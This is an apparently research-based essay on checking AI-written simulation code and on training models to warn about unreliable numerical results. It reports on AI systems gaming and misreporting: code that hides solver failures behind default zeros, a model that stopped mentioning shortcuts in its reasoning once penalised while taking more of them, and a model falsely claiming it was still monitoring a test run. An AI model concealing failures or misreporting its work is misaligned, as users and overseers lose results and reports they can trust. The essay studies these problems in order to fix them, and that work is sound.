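Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* that each additional conservation law rules out some wrong solutions, but nothing guarantees that the remaining ones are close to the right one. Friction weakens the test further, because energy then only has to avoid increasing. *PDECheck* (2026), a paper on software for auditing simulators, notes that a simulation with too much damping violates no energy law. If friction should remove 10% of the energy and the program removes 50%, the check still passes.

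A wrong solution can also pass a check of whether it satisfies the equation. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) describes a solution that matches the required starting and boundary values but is zero everywhere else. Zero satisfies the equation in question, so the residual is zero. Comparing the starting values with those one time step later would expose the sudden change to zero.

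### Comparing with a known case

The most informative check is usually to run the program on a problem with a known answer. If no such problem is available, the tester can make one by choosing a solution and then working out which problem it solves. Engineers call this the method of manufactured solutions.

Take the heated rod, where kT″ + q = 0, and suppose that the conductivity k is 30 and the temperature is zero at both ends. The tester chooses T = sin πx as the solution. Substituting it into the equation gives the heat supply:

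q = 30π² sin πx

The program should now return sin πx. If it uses a conductivity of 1, as one of GPT-5.4's files did, it returns 30 sin πx instead. A reversed sign or a missing term also gives a large error. Repeating the test with half the mesh spacing checks the method's order, since the error of a second-order method should fall by a factor of four.

*MOOSEnger* (2026), which presents an AI agent for writing MOOSE files, uses ten such problems, including heat conduction, fluid flow and elasticity. It separately checks whether each file matches the request, because a file can reproduce the right numbers without encoding everything the user asked for. Engineers have many other standard tests, such as the patch test, in which a block under uniform stretching must have the same strain throughout, however irregular the mesh. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues consider tests like this especially valuable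 for AI-written code because they help identify the kind of mistake that caused a failure.

A test case with a known answer checks only the code it runs. A test on a rod with constant conductivity won't reveal a fault in the code for temperature-dependent conductivity, or show that the model misread a number in the user's request.

### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, combined many of these checks in one system. An AI model first turns the user's request into a written specification of the region, equations, boundary and starting conditions, outputs and tolerance. The Judge then puts the specification through five gates before any code runs:

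1. The units must be consistent.
2. The boundary and starting conditions must be complete and compatible.
3. The problem must have a unique, stable solution, and the chosen method must be stable.
4. The specification must classify the problem correctly.
5. The required accuracy must be affordable.

The third gate can catch a time step that is too long. For example, an explicit simulation of sound travelling at 340 metres per second across 1 cm cells usually needs steps shorter than about 29 microseconds, so that the sound crosses at most one cell per step. In a methane combustion simulation with 325 reactions, the Judge rejected an explicit method because the equations were too stiff.

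If a specification fails, the system can redesign it up to three times before giving up. After the run, the Judge checks that the solution respects conservation, symmetry and physical limits and has a small residual. In one example without the Judge, a program for CT scans assumed that the scanner had turned through 360° instead of 180°. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are physically impossible. A check of physical limits would catch the negative values, although the cause was an error in the specification.

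Yang ran the system on 134 cases: 12 development problems, 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists and 50 inputs designed to cause failures.

| | Silent failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No Judge | 56 | 42% |
| Gates only | 8 | 6% |
| Gates and audit | 2 | 1.5% |

The system solved 64 of the outside scientists' 72 tasks (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. The third gate made the largest difference, and removing it alone reduced the number solved to 50. Removing the audit didn't change the number solved, but six more tasks had unphysical features that nobody flagged.

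### How far to trust the 1.5%

The 64 successes and the 1.5% measure different things, because a task can be unsuccessful without being a silent failure. The outside tasks ended as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no flag | 58 |
| Correct, but the audit raised a flag | 6 |
| Judge rightly rejected an ill-posed problem | 3 |
| Judge rejected an ambiguous request that the user could have fixed | 2 |
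| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

In seven of the eight unsuccessful tasks, the user got no answer and knew it. Three of those seven problems had no unique, stable answer, so a good system should not have given one. The eighth task produced a wrong answer, but Yang lists it as having failed the quality check, so the user presumably got a warning.

Both failures behind the 1.5% rate come from the 50 inputs designed to cause trouble. One is a buckling problem like the thin ruler, and the other is a fluid flow near the speed at which its pattern changes. In both, the program followed the wrong solution at a bifurcation. The full list of these inputs includes a third fault that the audit missed, and counting it would raise the rate to 2.2%.

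The rate also depends heavily on the mix of problems. On the outside tasks, the system apparently had no silent failures. Ten of the difficult inputs had solutions that looked accurate but were qualitatively wrong, and the audit missed two or three of them. Only two of the ten were explicitly labelled as bifurcations, and the audit missed both, so an engineer with a buckling problem shouldn't assume a 1.5% risk.

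Yang proposes three ways to detect bifurcations but hasn't tested them:

- Change the load or another parameter by 5% and see whether the solution changes by more than half.
- Check whether small disturbances of the solution grow.
- Rerun with five slightly different starting or boundary conditions and see whether the results vary by more than 10%.

On the ruler model, the first and third checks would miss the fault, because Newton's method starting near 0.05 still returns x = 0 after a 5% change in load or a tiny change in the guess. The second check would catch it, because disturbances grow at x = 0.

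The 42% for the system without the Judge is also uncertain. Yang reports wrong answers on 42% of the development problems (5 cases) and 47% of the outside tasks (34 cases). That leaves 17 of the 56 wrong answers for the 50 difficult inputs, a rate of 34%. It would be odd if inputs designed to break the system did so less often than scientists' ordinary problems. Some of the 34 cases from the outside tasks may have been visible failures, such as running out of memory, rather than silent ones.

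The results on the 12 development problems are weak evidence of reliability, because Yang used those problems to design the checks. A more serious weakness is that an AI model writes the specification, and Yang's error bound holds only if the specification is correct. Given 20 deliberately vague or contradictory requests, the model wrote the wrong equations four times. Yang writes in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%. Checking units can't detect a conductivity of 1 instead of 30, since both have the same units. The verifier for MOOSE files had the same problem when it relied on a model's interpretation of the request.

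Yang is also the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and calls this a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator collected the outside tasks before any of them ran, which makes the 64 out of 72 the most credible result. Three outside researchers also reran the development problems successfully, but they started from finished specifications, so they didn't test the step in which a model writes them. The underlying model is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text but the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement, which makes it hard to know what current models would add. The study is good evidence that automatic checks prevent many silent failures, but not that only 1.5% would remain elsewhere.

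### Prepared checks compared with written rules

A more tightly controlled experiment found much smaller benefits, partly because it tested a narrower question. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents faulty SciCode programs to repair. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could run Python, and had the same written rules with test inputs and tolerances. Half also had a ready-made program that ran the checks.

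One rule, for example, requires an atom's wave function to be zero at the outermost radius. In one repair, the check measured 1.0 there. After the agent rewrote the code that works inwards from that radius, the check measured zero, and the finished program passed all 14 steps of the task. Agents given only the written rules also completed this task.

| Set of tasks | Written rules only | With prepared checks |
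|---|---|---|
| 8 SciCode tasks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 7 further SciCode tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| 12 earlier SciCode tasks | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 tasks used in developing the checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 differential equation tasks | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The first two rows total 26 of 30 repairs with written rules and 29 of 30 with prepared checks. The checks did better on three tasks, worse on one, and the same on eleven. If they made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in five out of eight such experiments, so the result could easily be chance. The largest gain is on the five tasks used in developing the checks. In the first two sets, running the programs and checks took 87% more processor time with the prepared checks.

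This is compatible with Yang's result. Yang compared a system that checks its work with one that doesn't, while Ning and colleagues compared agents given prepared checks with agents that could write their own from the same rules. Much of the benefit of checking may come from knowing what to check.

For anyone designing warnings, the most useful finding is that the checks missed most of the original faults. All 15 starting programs in the first two sets were faulty, but the checks flagged only three. Ning and colleagues had thoroughly tested the checks for the seven further tasks. These checks accepted every correct program and caught all seven deliberately planted faults, but flagged only one of the seven programs with natural faults. Because a planted fault targets something the check measures and a natural one often doesn't, developers should also test their checks on real failures.

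Prepared checks helped in three tasks, but in two of them the checks had reported no violation in the starting program. In one of those two, a simulation of moving molecules, the agents used ordinary Python to find the faults in the pressure and the treatment of the boundaries. The search for faults should therefore continue even when the checks report no violation.

### When the program should warn and when the model should

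The program should issue the warning itself whenever it can calculate the evidence during a run, because the model may have written the code months earlier and tested it on sound inputs. Such evidence includes a solver that didn't converge, an error estimate above the tolerance, a conserved quantity that drifts, and a condition number too large for the accuracy of the data. The function for the two dyes should return a warning such as "Reading errors of 0.001 could double c₂" on every run where that is true.

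Automatic checks should also report when they could not run. The checks in *Rules to Tools* have a separate "unavailable" status, so users don't mistake a missing measurement for a pass. Developers can use these reports to label training examples.

Setting up the checks still requires the model's judgement. A program can't work out from the equations how accurate the data are or what the user wants to know. It also can't decide which laws apply. For example, a check for constant energy would raise a false alarm on every simulation with friction. The model has to get this information from the request or ask the user, who should also confirm the equations and coefficients behind the checks.

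Someone also has to interpret a failed check, because the check itself may be wrong. A model can often do this well, but it shouldn't be able to delete the program's warning. If it thinks a warning about energy drift is a false alarm because the system has friction, it should add that explanation and leave the measured drift visible to the user.

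## How current training can reward silence

Automatic checks can supply a warning that a model left out, but they don't explain why it was missing. Some models leave out warnings they could have given. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was much better at finding faults on request than at reporting them unprompted. Training may be part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If warnings add nothing to the reward, or reduce it, a model can learn to leave them out. This could happen in at least three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

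### Scoring by accuracy alone

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by answering and zero by saying "I don't know", so it scores better on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a program passes the program's tests.

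They propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the charge is t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average, so it should say that it doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one level of confidence. More doubt is acceptable in a rough plot than in the design of a bridge.

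A 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how accuracy scores can discourage developers from making a model more careful. The researchers gave four frontier models 4,326 factual questions, then had each model answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the more careful version would lose seven percentage points. If each right answer scored 1 and each wrong answer scored −1, GPT-5's average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

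That experiment changed only how the models were scored. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of training. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, although every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. They then tested the models on 246 problems that had become unanswerable because information was missing, vague or contradictory. None of the four replied "I don't know" to more than 2% of them. On the study's three sets of unanswerable questions, training reduced refusals in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%.

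In one of the original problems, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the missing number. The answer is 7, from a list that runs to 69. The altered problem doesn't mention that the list starts at 1. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which fits if the list runs from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits too. The model made the same mistake as a program that reports one of the ruler's three positions without mentioning the others.

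This is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make models less willing to admit doubt, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" for those, three of the four models refused 73–90% of the test problems. But the models date from 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the effect on frontier models could be quite different.

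The scoring argument applies less directly to numerical warnings. A model that says "I don't know" gives up any chance of a point, but a model can include a warning with its answer. For the two dyes, a model that returns c₂ = 1 and adds that it could easily be 2 earns the same point as one that returns only the number. Accuracy scoring therefore doesn't reward the model for the check behind the warning.

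Training on human ratings could discourage a model from warning about fragile code. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings often score confident answers higher too. A rater in a hurry might mark down a specific warning as if it were a vague hedge.

### When a crash costs more than a wrong number

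Training on programming tasks often rewards code that runs and passes tests. This can favour code that hides a failure. Consider a column that bows by 2 mm in the middle and would buckle under a load of 100 kN. A smaller load of P kN increases the bow to 2/(1 − P/100) mm. A program finds this value with an iterative solver, which raises an error if it hasn't converged after 50 rounds. A model might write the following code around it:

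```python
def bow(P):
    try:
        return solve(P)
    except RuntimeError:   # no convergence
        return 0.0

worst = max(bow(P) for P in [20, 40, 60, 80, 90])
```

| Load (kN) | True bow (mm) | Value returned (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

If the limit is 15 mm, the column passes, because the program reports a maximum of 10 mm. Convergence slows as the load approaches buckling, so the solver failed at the highest load, and the zero replaced the result that should have decided whether the column passes. Returning "not a number" instead of zero wouldn't have helped, because Python's `max` ignores it at the end of a list.

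Suppose the training task tests that the bow at 20 kN is 2.5 mm and that the program finishes for all five loads. The code above passes both tests. Without the `try` and `except` lines, it would crash and fail the second, so the version that hides the failure gets the higher reward. A version that allows the solver more rounds would also pass both tests and give the right answer, but it would earn no more reward than the one that hides the failure unless a third test checked the value at 90 kN.

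Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that this kind of reward explains why AI-written code tends to fail quietly. He ran a scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people to find patterns such as ignored errors and success messages after a failure. It found 0.435 serious cases per AI file, 1.8 times the 0.242 per human file. The AI files had more in each of the three programming languages, including Python.

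The comparison doesn't establish the cause, and Parris presents the role of rewards as a hypothesis. The files come from different projects, and some default values are deliberate. People write such code too, so models may have learned it from human examples.

Programmers' observations also suggest this, but they are less systematic. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (hapticpaper, 2026) summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* guest article in which Jamie Twiss described asking several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that used a column missing from the data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks, while newer ones tended to return code that ran but hid the problem. The test was small and informal, built on a single request. The trend may also have reversed since then. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report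 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, though cheating isn't quite the same as hiding a failed calculation.

A bad default value lowers the reward only if a test triggers it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code that agents had added to software projects and found that tests missed 81% of the lines inside Python's error-handling blocks. They also missed 63% of ordinary assignments, so much of the problem is that the code was poorly tested overall. The difference was much larger in Java, where tests missed 86% of error-handling lines and 16% of ordinary assignments, but the 86% is based on only 43 lines. If the tests in training have similar gaps, a default of zero will rarely lower the model's reward.

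AI code review may not catch the failures that tests miss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security repairs by coding agents, confirmed silent failures in 170 of 1,030 runs and found that neither passing tests nor AI review was enough to detect them. Parris also tried an AI reviewer, which reported one problem for every 44 that the scanner found. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, but a reviewer that reports so few problems would do little to discourage hidden failures if it also set the reward.

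The evidence that AI-written code often hides failures is therefore fairly good, but the claim that rewards cause this still rests mostly on argument. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same numerical tasks, with tests that trigger solver failures for only one of them, and then count the default values in each copy's code. No published experiment appears to have done this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that most discussion of how training changes a model's traits relies on qualitative arguments, and introduces a way to measure the pressures involved. The tendency to hide failures behind default values would be a good trait to study with this method.

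### Penalties on what a model admits

Google has published direct evidence that a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A shortcut here is a way to get the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

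Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

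Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, the run was small and not part of any production model's training. The model also recognized that it was taking a shortcut, while a model may not detect a numerical fault in its code.

The lesson also applies to developers who want to discourage excessive warnings. Suppose a grader deducts a point whenever a model writes that a result may be unreliable. The model can avoid the deduction by making the result reliable or by leaving out the warning. In the two-dye example, no better method can recover accurate concentrations from inaccurate readings, so the model can keep the point only by leaving out the warning. A developer should deduct points for a warning only if an independent check has found the problem sound, and should not score admissions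 of doubt in the written reasoning at all. Google gives the accidental penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write there.

### How much of the silence is ignorance

Many silent failures may happen because the model never noticed the fault, rather than because it hid it. In *Confident and Wrong*, GPT-5 submitted a repair on every run of 19 of the 50 tasks, and every repair failed. The agents had misread the task, and simple changes to the prompt did little to help. Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't help much either if the model was sure it was right.

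Two studies of agents that get data from outside tools show how much the explanation can depend on the situation. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value that a failed tool hadn't returned, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly, which suggests that the others mostly didn't know the tool had failed.

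In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a monitor attached a warning to suspicious results. The agents' stated confidence dropped and many mentioned the warning, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The agents had the same warning both times, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

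The two results are compatible if agents treat a missing value differently from a doubtful one. When a tool fails with an error, the agent has nothing to report, but a suspicious result still contains a number. Numerical code usually returns a doubtful value. SciPy's `solve`, for example, warns about an ill-conditioned matrix but still returns a full set of values. An agent may then pass on those values, much as some models stated that a beam problem was impossible and still reported "solved".

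Incentives probably explain a model's silence better than ignorance does when the fault is visible in a few lines of code. But some faults, such as a doubtful digit or a coarse grid, appear only after a calculation, and there ignorance is more likely because the model often hasn't run the check. The reward may be partly responsible for that too, since checking takes extra steps and training that never rewards them does little to teach them. Training that reverses these incentives would therefore have to reward the check as well as the warning.

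## How to train models to give warnings

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to reward a model for warning about numerically fragile code. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* calls models' ability to detect numerical instability "largely unexplored". To give a warning, a model must also report what it detects. The closest evidence comes from training that improves scientific code in general and from efforts to make models more open about their own failures.

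*SciWalker* (2026) presents a way to generate scientific coding problems by chaining functions from scientific libraries. Its researchers made 8,178 problems and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on the steps of SciCode problems rose from 29.3% to 39.2%. Better code has fewer faults to warn about, but SciCode doesn't measure whether the model would mention those that remain.

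A narrow skill may need even less data. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The researchers trained it on 4,633 examples, which they verified by running the code. On the benchmarks large enough for a conclusive comparison, the model clearly beat others with up to 756 billion parameters. Numerical code is harder to verify this way because each example also needs a reference solution.

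### Training a model to confess

The most relevant work on honesty is a method that Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI developed in 2025. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains, the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a "confession", a separate report with three parts:

1. a list of everything the answer should have achieved, including unstated requirements;
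2. an assessment of whether it achieved each item;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore loses no reward by admitting it, and gets a better score for its confession. Google's misapplied penalty instead lowered the reward for admitting shortcuts, and its model stopped mentioning them.

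In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, and "(18)" after the second, which has 19. In its confession, it reported that it had not kept to the word counts.

OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions or invent facts. On average, it misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calculates this rate over all responses, not only those with misbehavior, so a model that rarely misbehaved would score well even if it never confessed.

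*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the study, gives more detail. In 11 of the 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. The results of five tests for hallucination (invented facts) also show how often it confessed without cause:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

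The four figures add up to only 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the gap. Going by them, the model's confessions missed about 7% of its hallucinations, and about 21% of its sound answers drew false confessions. In these tests 78% of the confessions were right, largely because nearly half the answers contained a hallucination. If only a tenth of the answers had been faulty, the same rates would make two thirds of the confessions false. A developer looking for problems in a new model might accept that many false confessions, but an engineer probably wouldn't.

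In a further experiment, a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions, which made the reward easy to cheat. During training, the main model learned to fool the judge with wrong answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Admitting a trick was apparently easier than inventing a convincing cover story. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with limited data and computation.

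### Faults the model doesn't know about

Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. The second cause seriously limits the use of confessions for numerical code, where models often fail to detect that anything is wrong.

In a confession about the program that looks for sign changes between 0 and 4 in steps of 0.1 and reports one root out of three, the model would list "find every root between 0 and 4" as an objective and mark it as achieved. The confession would be honest but wrong. Its section on uncertainties might help, but only if the model has learned that a scan can step over two roots that are close together, which training it to be more candid would not teach it.

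Making the model check its work before it reports may help more. In a small reproduction of the method, the open model Qwen3-8B had to write five sentences of 12 or 18 words and put the word count after each. It got every length right in at most 10% of its attempts, and it usually wrote the requested numbers regardless of the real counts. Training on honest confessions made its reports more accurate. Untrained models also made far fewer wrong confessions when prompted to number every word before writing the report. Larger models were more likely to number the words without being told to.

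The reproduction has weaknesses. The prompt asked for word counts, so the model didn't develop the trick during training, and it stopped reporting honestly when a system prompt told it to claim full success. But the numbering result makes sense, and the same approach should work for the missed roots. The prompt could say, "Before you report, repeat the search with a step of 0.04 and compare the two lists." That search finds all three roots, so the model could correct its answer instead of disclosing an error.

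Confession training may have made GPT-5 Thinking's reports more thorough without making the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its reports at that stage. Greater thoroughness could still help with numerical warnings, since a more thorough model might mention the step length.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that honesty training works when it corrects actual lies. Such training raised a model's average honesty from 27% to 52% on five kinds of test that were not part of the training. In a separate experiment, a model was trained to give honest reports in a setting where it already gave them every time, and this had practically no effect elsewhere. A training set for numerical warnings should therefore concentrate on tasks where the model currently fails to warn. Anthropic's researchers also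 tried an output channel reserved for honest statements, but it did no better than training the ordinary answers to be honest. This suggests that warnings can go in the ordinary answer, where users will look for them.

### Anthropic's disclosure tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it said the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The announcement doesn't name the test behind this claim, but a test of "code summary honesty" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 seems the best match.

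In that test, the model receives the record of a programming session that went partly wrong. Some tests may have failed, a requested feature may be missing, or the programmer may have made a design decision without approval. The user then asks for a summary without asking about problems, and sometimes adds that it looks like the model did a great job. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls this a fivefold improvement, but the figures give a ratio of more than seven. The improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.7, was almost as large.

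In a second test, which is closer to numerical work, the model has to analyse a small dataset with existing code that handles bad data unreasonably, for example by replacing a broken measurement with zero. If four sensors read 19, 20, 20 and 21 and a fifth is broken, the code gives an average of 16 instead of 20. Earlier models, especially Opus 4.5, often noticed that the code was questionable but reported its results anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first to report no false numbers.

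Later models have mostly kept these gains:

- Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the summaries, according to Anthropic. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) puts the failure rate at 4.6% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, and at 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.
- Opus 5 flagged the planted data flaws every time, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports. It also did much better than earlier models at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour in simulated conversations, though some of its confessions were over-dramatic or distracting.
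- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that they have finished a task. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also found them more willing to state something false when a system prompt asks for it and the harm seems low.
- Opus 5.5 has the best overall score so far on Anthropic's behavioural audit, which now includes impossible tasks (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)). An overall score doesn't show how often the model discloses a fault in its code.

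All these tests come from the company that makes the models. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the 30 impossible mechanics problems is better evidence about OpenAI's current models than the confession study, which used a much older model.

Opus 4.8 may have improved partly because Anthropic removed some training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic dropped a training component it had used for Opus 4.7, which covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. Developers should therefore repeat any tests of warnings after each major change in training, even one unrelated to numerical code.

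Anthropic describes the tests as simple and short, and says that models are more likely to leave things out in long sessions. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026) quotes an example from the Opus 4.8 system card. During a three-day conversation, the model repeatedly said that it was watching an automated test run, although its monitoring had stopped. It admitted this as soon as the user asked directly. A model could do the same during a simulation that runs over a weekend, and a false report that the simulation is "still converging normally" is more dangerous than no report.

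### Why Opus 4.8 failed a similar test

Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible mechanics problems, which seems inconsistent with its 3.7% failure rate on summaries. Scoring explains some of the gap, because another eight replies stated the fault but still reported "solved", so they didn't count as rejections. Including those replies, Opus 4.8 disclosed about half the faults.

The other half probably reflects a difference in difficulty. The programming sessions already contain the evidence, as a failed test or a missing feature, and the model only has to include it in the summary. In a mechanics problem, the model has to calculate the load at which the beam collapses and compare it with the load in the question. In half of these problems, Opus 4.8 apparently didn't do this or drew the wrong conclusion.

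The two tests also require different kinds of answers. Writing a summary encourages the model to look back over the work, while a request for a bending moment can be answered with just a number. This may be why adding a "flawed" status to the answer format had such a large effect.

Fragile code is more like the mechanics problems. The output of `numpy.linalg.solve` doesn't show that the second dye's concentration could be twice as high. A model that learned only to summarise visible failures would probably miss this, so the training has to include faults that show up only after a calculation.

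### A proposed training procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons. It is a design, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Generate fragile and sound versions of each task, using the same wording for both.
2. Run the model's program and compare the result with a reference solution.
3. Reward correct numbers, specific warnings about unreliable results, and silence about reliable ones.
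4. Keep some types of fault out of the training and test the model on them afterwards.
5. Test whether the model still solves ordinary problems as well as before.

For the first step, a short program can create thousands of versions of a task, each with new numbers. The examples below all come from faults described earlier.

| Fault | Fragile version | Sound version | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
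| Missed roots | Two roots at 1.02 and 1.07 | Two roots at 1.05 and 1.75 | A routine that finds all roots of a polynomial |
| Cancellation | (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 10⁻⁸ | The same formula at x = 0.1 | The same formula with 50 digits |
| Skipped pulse | A rate of 100 from t = 50 to 50.01 | A rate of 0.02 from t = 25 to 75 | A run that stops at the start and end of the pulse |
| Inaccurate data | Two similar dyes, readings accurate to 0.001 | The same dyes, readings accurate to 0.0000001 | Repeated solutions with slightly different readings |

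The set also needs safe tasks that look dangerous, such as an equation with a large coefficient that cancels out. Otherwise the model might learn to react to large numbers. As in the paired test, many of the requests should sound like routine work.

A fragile task doesn't always lead to an unreliable result. If the model uses the half-angle formula, there is no cancellation and nothing to warn about. The developer should therefore label each attempt separately, after running the code:

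- **Reliable:** the result agrees with the reference solution to within, say, 1%, and errors in the data can't change it by more than that.
- **Doubtful data:** the program is correct, but errors in the data could change the result by more than 1%.
- **Wrong:** the result differs from the reference by more than 1%, although a better program could have avoided this.

It is best to leave out borderline cases, such as an error of 0.9%, and tasks on which two reference methods disagree. Wrong labels can cause training to penalize correct warnings, as the first answer key of InterFLOPBench would have done. A numerical analyst should check a sample of the cases in which the model gives a detailed warning about a result labelled reliable.

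### When a warning is worth giving

The reward should reflect what a warning is worth to the user. Suppose that a true warning saves 20 hours of work based on a bad number, and a false alarm costs one hour of unnecessary checking. If the probability of a fault is p, a warning saves 20p hours on average and costs 1 − p hours. It is worth giving when

20p > 1 − p

or p > 1/21, which is about 4.8%. In general, if a true warning saves B and a false alarm costs C, the model should warn when p is above C/(B + C). For a rough plot, where a true warning might save only two hours, the threshold is one third. For a bridge it could be far below 1%. The prompt should therefore tell the model what the result is for, or the model should ask.

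The model can often do better by running a check before it decides whether to warn. Suppose the check is always right and takes the equivalent of 0.1 hours. If p is the probability of a fault, checking first and warning only if there is a fault is worth 20p − 0.1 hours on average, while warning immediately is worth 20p − (1 − p). Checking is better than warning immediately for any p below 90%, and better than saying nothing for any p above 0.5%. Real checks are less reliable, but a model that thinks a fault is 10% likely should nearly always run one.

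### Rewarding numbers, warnings and silence

The following rewards produce the 4.8% threshold:

| Result | With a correct, specific warning | With no warning | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | – | 1 | 0.95 |
| Doubtful data | 1 | 0 | – |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | – |

A warning about a real fault adds 1 point in both of the lower rows, and a false alarm subtracts 0.05, which keeps the ratio of 20 to 1. In the last row, a wrong result with a good warning gets 0.5, half of what the model would get for fixing the fault. Otherwise, the model could write a careless formula, warn about it and still get full marks. For the two dyes, no program can fix the readings, so a correct calculation with a warning gets the full point.

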